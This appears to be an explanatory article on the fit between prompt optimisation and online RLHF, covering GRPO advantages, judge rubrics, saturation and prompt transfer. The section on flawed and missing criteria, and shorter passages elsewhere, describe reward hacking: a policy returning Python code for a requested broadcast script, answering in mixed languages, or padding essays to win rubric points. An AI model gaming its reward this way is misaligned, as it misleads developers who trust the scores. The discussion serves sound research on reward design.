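# Why separate prompt optimisation does not fit online RLHF

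## Online RLHF, prompt optimisation, and where prompts enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives behaviour a numerical score, and the system learns by trial and error to raise that score. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a persuasive essay or a helpful reply, but most people can say which of two essays they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to 2011, when two groups of researchers independently proposed inferring a goal from comparisons between behaviours, though the name came later.

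Prompt optimisation improves a language model's results by searching for better wording of its input, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers can use it on the same system as RLHF, but finding a good prompt first and then training with it is poorly suited to online RLHF. A prompt search measures how well a wording works with one particular model, and online RLHF changes the model slightly at every step.

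### One step of online RLHF

The model in training goes by the name of policy. For any query $x$ it gives each possible response $y$ a probability, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A checkpoint is the policy's weights at one moment of training. A step of online RLHF runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of queries from the training set.
2. Sample one or more responses to each query from the current policy. These sampled responses are rollouts.
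3. Score the rollouts.
4. Adjust the weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable and low-scoring ones less so.
5. Go back to the beginning with the new policy.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward minus a penalty, here in the plain form that *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives it:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, R(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\big]$$

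$R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to query $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty makes the policy less likely to produce strange text that happens to score well, which is one form of reward hacking (raising the measured reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure).

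The expectation is over responses from $\pi_\theta$ itself, so each change in the weights also changes the distribution of responses that the reward is used to rank.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) sets out the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. It puts the value of $\beta$ that worked best for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, at around 0.01 to 0.02. With $\beta = 0.02$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^5$, or about 150. A real run need not reach this optimum, but it moves in that direction, so small differences in reward can have large effects on behaviour. Some recipes omit the penalty, including *P²O*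 (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains on mathematics.

It remains to decide how hard to push on each rollout. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward that the policy can expect, and compares each rollout with the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same query and compares each with the others. The result is the advantage of rollout $i$:

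$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four essays on one topic score 5, 5, 7 and 7, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training then makes the last two essays more probable and the first two less probable. GRPO also limits how far a single update can change the probability of any word, and it puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 rollouts per question and one weight update after each round of sampling.

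Scores of 8, 8, 10 and 10 would have produced the same advantages, because only differences within the group count. If all four scores are equal, whether high or low, every essay has an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from the query. Lu and colleagues call this advantage collapse. A scoring standard is useful to GRPO only while it separates the current policy's responses, and it stops being useful at saturation, when nearly all responses meet it.

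### Online and offline, reward model and judge

Offline preference training collects responses and comparisons once, from a fixed model, and then trains on that data. Li and Yan note that most RLHF implementations work this way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) usually does too. It skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, widening the gap between their probabilities relative to the reference policy.

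*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares offline, periodic and online RLHF on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The offline version took all its comparisons from responses of the starting model. The periodic version gathered 400 batches of comparisons at a time from the latest policy, then trained again from the start on everything collected so far. The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 queries. For the same number of comparisons, the periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one. The best result came from an online version that also chose to compare the pairs of responses on which its reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched what offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction came from online training and the choice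 of pairs together, and the comparisons were made by a larger reward model instead of human raters. Earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, and the team had to add a small positive constant to the training signal to prevent this.

*DeepSeekMath* includes a smaller comparison that isolates the source of the responses. It fine-tuned a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, sampled either from the initial model or from the current one. The two versions did about equally well early in training, but the online version was clearly ahead later. The paper attributes the early similarity to the initial and current models hardly differing at first, so that their solutions hardly differed either. The task had checkable answers, and the comparison tested the effect of stale responses rather than stale prompts.

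In Asghari and colleagues' online runs, the reward model changed along with the policy. Training with a fixed reward source is still online if the current policy generates the responses being scored.

That source can be a learned reward model or a judge. A learned reward model is a network trained on comparisons to output a number for any response. A judge is a general language model that follows written instructions for scoring or comparing responses. Training on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF statistically as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI system does.

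*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of RLAIF. In the first, a language model labelled pairs of responses and a reward model trained on the labels. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts and their summaries. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, against 73% for ordinary RLHF, and split evenly when they compared RLAIF and RLHF directly. The second version, direct RLAIF, had no reward model. A judge rated every rollout from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Evaluators preferred its summaries to the first version's 60% of the time when both used equally small judges.

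The direct version was developed to avoid staleness. As the policy changes, a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses has to score text that is less and less like its training data. A judge was not trained on those responses, so it avoids this problem, but it still uses instructions written before training began.

Prompt optimisation can be applied to a judge because a judge has text to edit. Developers can change its standard by rewriting a paragraph, whereas changing the standard of a learned reward model requires gathering new comparisons and training it again. Judge prompts range from very short to elaborate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), people write questions such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward depends on the probability the judges assign to the desired reply; the questions and their weights stay fixed. The judge prompt in *Dynamic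 Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024) lists several aspects of quality, gives reasons for choosing them, and asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each. A list of criteria like this, often with weights, is called a rubric.

### How a prompt search works

A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's performance even when the weights do not change. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into an instruction for competition mathematics, and the share of problems that GPT-5 Mini solved fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. This was a deliberate search for wording that lowers performance, whereas prompt optimisation normally searches for wording that raises it.

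Lu and colleagues give the standard objective. With $a$ for the expected answer, it reads:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a) \sim D_{\mathrm{val}}}\big[\, S(M(z,x),\, a) \,\big]$$

Here $z$ is a candidate prompt, $M(z,x)$ is the model's output for that prompt and input $x$, and $S$ is the score. The goal is to find the $z$ with the highest average score on a validation set, the examples a developer sets aside for choosing between candidates. The formula treats $M$ as frozen and does not account for changes to the model during or after the search, so $z^*$ is the best prompt for that $M$ on those examples.

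Since there is no gradient to follow through ordinary text, the search proceeds by trial and error. It starts from a handwritten prompt and proposes variants. It runs the frozen model with each variant on validation examples, scores the outputs, and keeps the best prompts. It then changes those prompts, typically by having a language model rewrite them, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

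GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a widely used recent version of this loop. It splits the available examples into one set for feedback and another for selection. In each round, it takes a prompt from its pool and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set. It collects the scores and any text the run produced, such as the model's reasoning, compiler errors, or a list of rubric items that the output failed. A second language model receives all this together with the old prompt and writes a new one. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the small batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.

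To choose which prompt to mutate next, GEPA keeps those that achieve the top score on at least one example, discards any that another prompt dominates, and samples from the rest in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score. Always mutating the prompt with the best average tends to limit the search to refinements of one idea. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, that approach raised the average score by 6.05 points, compared with 12.44 for GEPA's method.

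One of the tasks requires two document searches to answer a question. The starting prompt for the second search was a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. The evolved prompt fills most of a page and includes instructions to target the information still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second query should be about the region.

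GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score across six tasks from 45.23 to 54.85, while GRPO raised it to 48.91. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task and GEPA between about 1,800 and 7,100. GRPO, which trains the weights, still scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, by 38 to 32. Each run changed either the prompt or the weights, and the scores come from task metrics, not human preferences. Agrawal and colleagues also tested the prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini. These raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points, while prompts from a search on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.19. A prompt can evidently keep much of its value on another model and still do worse than one optimised for that model.

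### Three prompts in one training run

This kind of search could optimise any of three texts in online RLHF. The judge prompt specifies what the judge should reward, often with a rubric. The policy instruction is a system prompt or template given to the policy along with the query. The training query is the user request itself.

In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on about 26,000 writing tasks from English proficiency exams, a collection of persuasive essays and the Reddit forum Change My View. Each task is a training query, and one might be whether cities should ban cars from their centres. The small model, which is the policy, writes an essay. A much larger model, the judge, receives the task, the essay and a rubric, and returns a score. The rubric and the instructions around it form the judge prompt, which stays the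 same for the whole run in standard RLAIF.

To complete the picture, imagine a line ahead of every writing task that tells the policy to outline both sides before taking a position. That would be a policy instruction. (It is an addition for illustration; the method of Kim and colleagues works on the rubric.)

The rubric, the policy instruction and the topic each affect a different part of the training step. A new rubric changes the scores given to the same essays, and therefore their advantages. A new policy instruction changes which essays the policy is likely to write on the same topic. A new topic also changes the essays, and it may change how much they differ in quality, which determines whether GRPO can learn anything from them.

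A developer could tune any of the three with a separate search, which runs before, after or beside training without feedback from the changing policy. A coupled search uses the current policy's rollouts to choose the prompt and feeds the result back into training. For the essay task, a separate search might test rubrics on essays from the untrained model and keep the one whose scores agree best with those of experienced teachers. The judge would then apply that rubric to some 400 batches during training, each from a policy a little further from the untrained model.

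## Why the best prompt changes when the policy changes

A search on the untrained model's essays finds the rubric that works best for those essays. Whether it is still the best by batch 400 depends on the weights, so the value of a prompt needs two arguments, the prompt $z$ and the weights $\theta$. For a policy instruction, the value is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes under it:

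$$J(z,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z,x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The best prompt for given weights is then $z^*(\theta) = \arg\max_z J(z,\theta)$. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) writes the usual search objective in nearly this form. Its formula includes $\theta$ but holds it fixed, whereas online RLHF updates $\theta$ during training.

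The values of the other two prompts also depend on what the policy writes, and therefore on $\theta$. A judge prompt is good if the judge's scores agree with trusted ratings of the current policy's responses. A training query is good if the current policy can learn from it, which under GRPO requires the policy's rollouts on that query to differ in reward.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the time of the search and $\theta_T$ the weights after $T$ training steps. The loss from keeping the old prompt is

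$$L_T = J(z^*(\theta_T),\theta_T) - J(z^*(\theta_0),\theta_T)$$

The loss is the gap between what the best prompt for the later weights would achieve and what the old prompt achieves with those same weights, so it is never negative.

Suppose a developer has two instructions for the essay policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. Before training, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.55, so the developer keeps A. After training, A scores 0.75, which is 0.07 lower than the 0.82 B would score. The developer can't see this gap in the training log because it contains only A's scores, which rose by 0.15.

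### How long a measured lead lasts

A's early lead was 0.05. The derivation below shows how far the policy can move before that lead stops being reliable. It was made for this example, not taken from the literature, and uses only two standard facts about probability distributions.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward cannot move by more than this distance. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance itself to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, with the KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over queries, is at most $K$ under each prompt, then for each prompt

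$$|J(z,\theta_T) - J(z,\theta_0)| \;\le\; \sqrt{K/2}$$

In the worst case, A's score falls by $\sqrt{K/2}$ and B's rises by the same amount. If A leads by $\Delta$, it is therefore guaranteed to stay ahead while $2\sqrt{K/2} < \Delta$, or equivalently $K < \Delta^2/2$. For $\Delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.00125 nats.

A limit of 0.00125 nats allows very little movement. A policy whose success rate under some prompt rises from 50% to 52.5% has moved at least that far. The limit covers the whole response, so for a 500-word essay it allows an average of 0.0000025 nats per word. A lead of 0.20 would be safe up to 0.02 nats, which is sixteen times as much but still small for a training run meant to change behaviour.

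Beyond the limit, the order of A and B may change. It would reverse right at the limit only if training hurt A and helped B by the greatest possible amounts, but a policy that trains under A will usually get better under A. The calculation also treats the lead of 0.05 as exact. With pass-or-fail rewards and 100 validation examples, the standard error of a score near 0.60 is about 0.05, so the lead may be due to chance.

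The same limit applies to two judge prompts if $J$ is the share of responses that the judge scores correctly. In that case, the judge's weights stay fixed and only the responses change.

### The prompt also changes what the policy learns

The dependence runs the other way as well. When the policy trains under prompt $z$, the gradient of its expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J(z,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid z,x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid z,x)\big]$$

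The prompt affects which responses the policy samples, and the update then changes the probability of those responses given the same prompt. Two runs that start from identical weights but use different prompts will therefore end with different weights.

This can trap a developer who optimises the prompt and the weights separately. Take two settings of the weights and two prompts, with invented scores:

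| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights W1** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Weights W2** | 0.5 | 0.8 |

When the policy starts at W1, a prompt search picks A, which scores 0.6 there, over B, which scores 0.5. Training under A then stays at W1, because W2 scores only 0.5 with A, and the next prompt search picks A again. W2 with B scores 0.8, but alternating between the two searches never reaches that pair if each move has to raise the score, because changing only the prompt or only the policy lowers it. Reaching W2 with B requires training under B while B still scores lower than A.

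The loss $L_T$ is zero here because A is the best prompt for W1. It measures the loss from using an outdated prompt, but not the loss when the training prompt keeps the policy from reaching better weights.

With real models, as in the table, which weights are better can depend on the prompt. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) ranked models by their scores with default prompts and again after prompt optimisation. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was on average below 0.5. In the chess experiments of Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% of the puzzles with a one-line instruction, against about 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2. The best prompt optimiser for Flash Lite raised its score to 33.9%. Muse Spark gained less than a percentage point from its best optimiser and Luna gained nothing, so Flash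 Lite overtook both.

Training strengthens the link between the policy and its prompt, because the weights adapt to the prompt in use. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The models usually scored best with the template used in training, and mismatched templates lowered their scores on some tasks.

Lu and colleagues found a larger effect in mathematics. Their method adds helpful templates to problems that the policy mostly fails, then trains the policy to produce the resulting solutions without the template. The policy trained this way averaged 65.2% on six benchmarks. When they trained the policy on the same kind of solutions with the template still in place, the average fell to 55.6%, below plain GRPO's 60.5%. The policy had come to depend on the templates, which the tests did not use.

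This adaptation partly protects a fixed policy instruction. If the policy trains under A throughout and keeps A afterwards, A has a good chance of being the best prompt for the final weights, and $L_T$ will be small. The developer's situation may still fall in the top left cell of the table.

The evidence is mixed on whether a developer could avoid that cell by picking the prompt that scores highest before training, and none of it comes from preference training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two templates and with none. The starting scores differed a lot, since this model answers well without a template and an ill-fitting one damages its performance. With a suitable set of questions, reinforcement learning brought all three versions to about 40%, so an initial lead here mostly reflected damage that training would have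 repaired. When the training questions were too narrow, the run with the ill-fitting template levelled off at a lower score.

*Training Prompt Matters* (2026) gives more support for measuring prompts early. It fine-tuned models on sequences of tasks and found that training prompts with a lower loss before the update tended to give better results afterwards on tasks outside the training set. But it measured that loss just before the model learned the task, so the result supports choosing prompts with the current weights. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the best single training template was the same across fully fine-tuned models on only about 30% of datasets. Choosing a template at random gave the most stable results.

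Lu and colleagues report a case in which the model trained with higher-scoring templates ended up weaker. At the end of the first training epoch, two of their runs had the same weights and the same list of hard problems, and differed only in which model had written the templates. Templates by Kimi-K2, a much stronger model, averaged 24.4% on held-out hard problems, while templates by the policy's own starting version averaged 16.2%. After the full run, the model trained with Kimi-K2's templates averaged 57.9% on the benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for the other. Lu and colleagues suggest that a policy can't learn from reasoning too different from what it would produce itself.

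This is plausible, but the comparison cannot show whether it is true. The two runs also used different templates in every later epoch, and on a second training set the order reversed, with Kimi-K2's templates reaching 65.2% and the self-written ones 62.4%. Either way, a prompt's score on the current weights is different from its value for training, so a search that measures only the score may choose badly even when the score is up to date.

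### Two conflicts between prompt search and online training

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) identifies two conflicts between evolutionary prompt search and online reinforcement learning. Its method, E-SPL, evolves system prompts while the policy trains.

The first conflict concerns the need for a stationary fitness landscape. In evolutionary search, the fitness landscape assigns each candidate its score, and it is stationary if those scores stay the same throughout the search. The scores stored in a pool such as GEPA's stay comparable only while the weights are frozen, because once the weights change, the pool contains scores from several different policies.

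In the earlier example, a search running alongside training might record a score of 0.60 for A at the start, then generate a new instruction, C, near the end and record 0.70 for it. C would appear to beat A by 0.10, although A would now score 0.75. The search would discard the better prompt because comparing C's new score with A's old one makes an improvement from training look like an improvement from C.

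Prompt search and training also conflict over data. A prompt search needs separate rollouts on held-out examples, while training already produces rollouts from the current policy on its own batches. Refreshing all the stored scores would fix the stale comparison, but it takes many rollouts. Lu and colleagues used a validation set of 300 problems, and scoring ten prompts on a set of that size takes 3,000 rollouts. One training iteration in E-SPL's mathematics runs takes 150 (ten problems, three system prompts and five rollouts for each pair). Either training waits for the search, or the weights change before the scores are ready.

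E-SPL avoids both problems by comparing prompts only within the same iteration, using the training rollouts. It selects only from the ten newest prompts to avoid stale ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on mathematics and search questions with checkable answers. Their design assumes that the relative performance of prompts changes as the policy trains, but they do not measure how quickly the ranking of a fixed set of prompts changes.

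### How well prompts transfer between models

Measuring $L_T$ directly would require scoring the same prompts on successive checkpoints of one RLHF run and searching for a new prompt at each checkpoint. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies take a prompt optimised for one model and run it on another. Two unrelated models differ far more than two neighbouring checkpoints, so these results probably overstate $L_T$ over a short stretch of training.

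Most of them also test only whether the transferred prompt beats the new model's unoptimised starting prompt. This is a lower bar than $L_T$, which compares the transferred prompt with the best prompt for that model.

Results are mixed even on this easier test. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt found for each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a system that chooses among the legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven, by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. A large gain on the original model is therefore a poor predictor of how widely a prompt will work. The starting instruction was also deliberately minimal, a single sentence asking for the best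 move, so any sensible guidance had plenty of room to help.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested eleven models on a language inference task and found less transfer. System prompts optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by an average of 1.4% relative to their own baselines. Transfer between two models could also help in one direction but not the other. *APO-DD* (2026) tested prompts for separating the interwoven conversations in a chat log. Prompts in one format, optimised for Qwen3.5-9B, consistently helped that model but made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with its starting prompt in most configurations. Prompts in another format did at least as well as the starting prompt on Gemma.

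Other studies are more encouraging about transfer between models. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks usually beat the initial prompts on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, though the gains were generally smaller and in a few cases negative. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts as far as it could for one model, then tested the shortened prompts on five others. It calls transfer "the common case, not the exception", but some prompts failed to transfer, and at temperature zero the one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on none of the other models. The shortening was meant to preserve the full prompt's performance, which may be easier to carry over than an improvement tuned to one model's mistakes.

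Successive versions of one developer's model are a closer analogy to checkpoints, though still a loose one. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) tested prompts for school mathematics, including some optimised for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. These generally helped that model and two unrelated open models, but the original handwritten prompt beat them all on OpenAI's later gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a company that had to rework its application's prompts as it moved through successive GPT versions. These are separate product releases, so neither case shows how many training steps it takes for a prompt to go out of date.

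A few experiments allow a direct estimate of the loss from reusing another model's prompt, because they also optimise a prompt for the new model. In the GEPA experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 3.19 points lower on average with prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B than with its own. *PMPO* (2025) reports a grid of such comparisons for a task about following directions. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.772 with its own prompt and 0.584 with the one optimised for Qwen2.5-32B, a loss of 0.188. For Qwen2.5-14B, the loss was only 0.004.

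In the paper's own figures, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.860 with the prompt from Qwen2.5-32B and 0.800 with its own, an exception to the paper's claim that prompts consistently do best on the model they came from. Similarly, in the chess experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6% with Jev's prompt and 16.3% with the best optimiser run on DeepSeek V4 Pro itself.

By definition $L_T$ can't be negative, so in these cases the search on the new model evidently failed to find its best prompt. Search error can be larger than the loss from using a prompt optimised for another model. A new search during training may therefore fail to improve on the old prompt, so the old prompt should stay among the candidates.

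### When a separate search does no harm

Keeping an old prompt does no harm if it is still the best one, even if its score has changed. If A had risen from 0.60 to 0.75 and B from 0.55 to 0.70, both old scores would have been badly out of date, but A would still have been the right choice. The old prompt is more likely to remain the best when its lead is large, when training changes the policy only a little, or when the prompt supplies something every checkpoint needs, such as the required output format.

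Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that prompt rankings can persist as the policy changes. E-SPL's ratings, which accumulate over many iterations while the weights change, predicted which system prompts would do better on test problems. Since E-SPL keeps replacing its prompts, this result applies to prompts that competed recently, not to a prompt chosen before training. They also found that evolving instructions first and then training did better than either alone, but not as well as doing both at the same time.

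It is also safe to search for the policy instruction separately once the policy has finished training. The weights no longer change, so a search objective that holds the model fixed is correct, and a developer can run GEPA or any similar method on the final checkpoint. By then it is too late to optimise the judge prompt, because its scores have already shaped the weights.

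## How a fixed judge prompt loses accuracy during training

While the judge prompt stays fixed, the policy learns to write responses that score well under it. The prompt's criteria may then stop distinguishing between the policy's responses, or the policy may find responses that score well without being good.

### Saturation

Suppose the essay rubric has a single criterion, a clear thesis, worth up to 5 points. By batch 400 the policy always states its thesis clearly, so all four essays on a topic score 5 and every advantage is zero, though the essays may still vary in quality. Now suppose the judge uses a finer criterion, such as how well the thesis answers the strongest objection, and scores the same essays 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the policy can learn from these essays.

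Most rubrics have several criteria, and these saturate at different times. A saturated criterion adds the same number to every total, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies the remaining differences. Suppose a judge scores four essays on thesis, evidence and paragraphing, with 5 points for each. If all four get full marks on thesis and evidence, and 4, 4, 5 and 5 on paragraphing, the totals are 14, 14, 15 and 15 and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training now pushes towards tidier paragraphs as hard as it once pushed towards better arguments. If the one-point difference is only noise in the judge's scores, training pushes just as hard towards essays that are no better than the others.

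In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked how rubric criteria saturated while they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts. GPT-5.4 wrote the initial rubric for each query by comparing eight scripts from the untrained policy, so the criteria initially described real differences between scripts. Each time a query came up in training, Qwen3.7-Plus, the judge, scored eight new scripts. A criterion counts as saturated when all eight get full marks on it. A criterion on which all eight do badly also contributes nothing to the advantages, but Tian and colleagues keep it because it may describe something the policy has yet to learn.

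The share of initial criteria that had saturated at least once rose throughout training, and it rose faster towards the end. The number of replacements gives an idea of the scale. In its main version, RARE replaces up to three saturated criteria for a query as soon as they appear, and it did this in 3,336 of the 10,688 groups of scripts in training, or 31%. (Some of the criteria it replaced were themselves replacements.)

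In one of these groups, all eight scripts had full marks for including the elements the user had asked for. GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one about whether the story explains its events. One script kept full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another dropped to zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

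Across all the replacements, the new criteria produced differing scores in 78.2% of the groups where the old ones had produced none. This overstates the improvement, because RARE selects criteria for replacement when they happen to give every script in a group the same score. Tian and colleagues also sampled fresh scripts at the end of the first pass through the data and scored them with 940 of the old and new sets. The new criteria gave differing scores in 52.6% of groups, while the old criteria still left at least one script short of full marks in 44.0%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 43.0% for the new criteria and 33.7% for the old. Saturation in one group of eight is therefore weak evidence that a criterion has no further use, and smaller groups are even less reliable. When Tian and colleagues drew four scripts at random from a group of eight, 13.2% of the draws showed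 saturation where the full group did not.

Replacing the criteria during training improved the scripts. On a 100-point scale combining twelve fixed quality measures, the untrained model scored 63.66, training with a fixed rubric for each query reached 71.98, and RARE reached 75.80. The two trained scores are averages over four runs. Fixed rubrics thus produced about two thirds of the total gain, so a separately written rubric can improve a model considerably before it becomes outdated. Changing the rubric doesn't guarantee better results. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that change criteria during training, including Kim and colleagues' Meta Policy Optimization, and both scored lower than the corresponding fixed rubrics.

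### Old and new rubrics from the same checkpoint

Comparing whole runs can't show how much of the gap between them is due to an outdated rubric. After the first revision, the two policies write different scripts. Later revisions respond to those scripts, and sampling differences also build up, so by the end the runs differ in far more than the age of their rubrics.

Tian and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which all queries for one type of video shared a rubric of six criteria. They trained with the original rubric until the first revision, about a sixth of the way through the run, and then split the training into two branches. One branch kept the original rubric. The other switched to a version that GPT-5.4 had revised after seeing scripts from the latest three steps. Both branches started from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser state, random state and query order,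 and each kept its rubric fixed for the next 20 steps. GPT-5.4 scored both on the full test set every five steps, using the twelve fixed measures. They ran the experiment once for each of three video types: 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action.

Averaged over the three types, the branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 points after 20, and it finished ahead in all three. The lead would be expected to grow if the new rubric gives slightly better directions at every step. For comparison, a whole run with the original shared rubric gained 9.15 points over the untrained model.

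The branches differ only in their rubrics, so the gap must come from the rubric or from randomness in generating and scoring the responses. The branches also come from one checkpoint of one run, a comparison that the studies of transfer between unrelated models could not make. The evidence is still thin, because each video type had only one revision, with no error estimate, and a lead of 0.12 could easily be noise. GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and graded the results, so the revisions may have moved the rubrics closer to how GPT-5.4 already grades.

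The design doesn't fully separate the effect of the rubric's age from the effect of editing it, either. The revised rubric was both newer and a second draft, and a second draft based on the untrained policy's scripts might also have beaten the first. A third branch using such a draft would separate the two effects.

### Flawed and missing criteria

Unlike saturation, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from a criterion, reward hacking trains the policy towards the wrong behaviour. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) say that a response hacks the rubric if it scores about as well as a good reference response but its true quality is much lower. They distinguish two causes, a flawed criterion and a missing one.

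A flawed criterion has a loophole in its wording. In one example, a user asked for the script of a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the output be "a script". The policy returned Python code, which is a script in another sense.

In another example, the prompt was in Arabic and the rubric listed what the response should contain. The policy answered in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and stray symbols. The listed criteria were all sound, but none required the response to stay in one language.

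The natural repair is to rewrite a criterion if it is flawed and add one if it is missing. This distinction is less strict in practice, and CARE closed both of these loopholes by adding a criterion. A response that breaks such an added criterion gets a reward of zero, however well it meets the others.

An error in the rubric may do no visible harm for a long time. Li and colleagues show why with an idealised version of training, in which each step multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With a fixed rubric, after $T$ steps the odds of a good response $y^+$ against a bad one $y^-$ are

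$$\frac{\pi_T(y^+)}{\pi_T(y^-)} = \frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\; e^{\,T\eta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]}$$

Suppose a judge correctly gives a sound essay 0.70, but gives a padded essay 0.75 instead of the 0.60 it deserves because the rubric overvalues length. At first the policy is 20 times as likely to write the sound essay. With $\eta = 1$, each step shrinks those odds by about 5%. After 30 steps, the sound essay is still more than 4 times as likely, but after 60 the two are about equally likely, and from then on the padded essay is more likely. The rubric has not changed, but the policy now writes the essays it misjudges more often. If the developer corrects the padded essay's score at step 30, the odds start to shift back toward the sound essay.

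This model penalises large single steps but not the total distance from the original policy. A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy would eventually stop the drift. By the earlier formula for the best policy, $\beta = 0.02$ would leave the sound essay about 1.6 times as likely as the padded one, while $\beta = 0.01$ would leave the padded one about seven times as likely as the sound one.

CARE is designed to catch such errors early. At each step, it takes the policy's highest-scoring response to each query and has a judge compare it with a reference response that GPT-4.1 wrote before training. If the judge finds hacking, CARE repairs the rubric. Otherwise, it looks for the most important quality difference between the two responses and adds it to the criteria, which also counters saturation.

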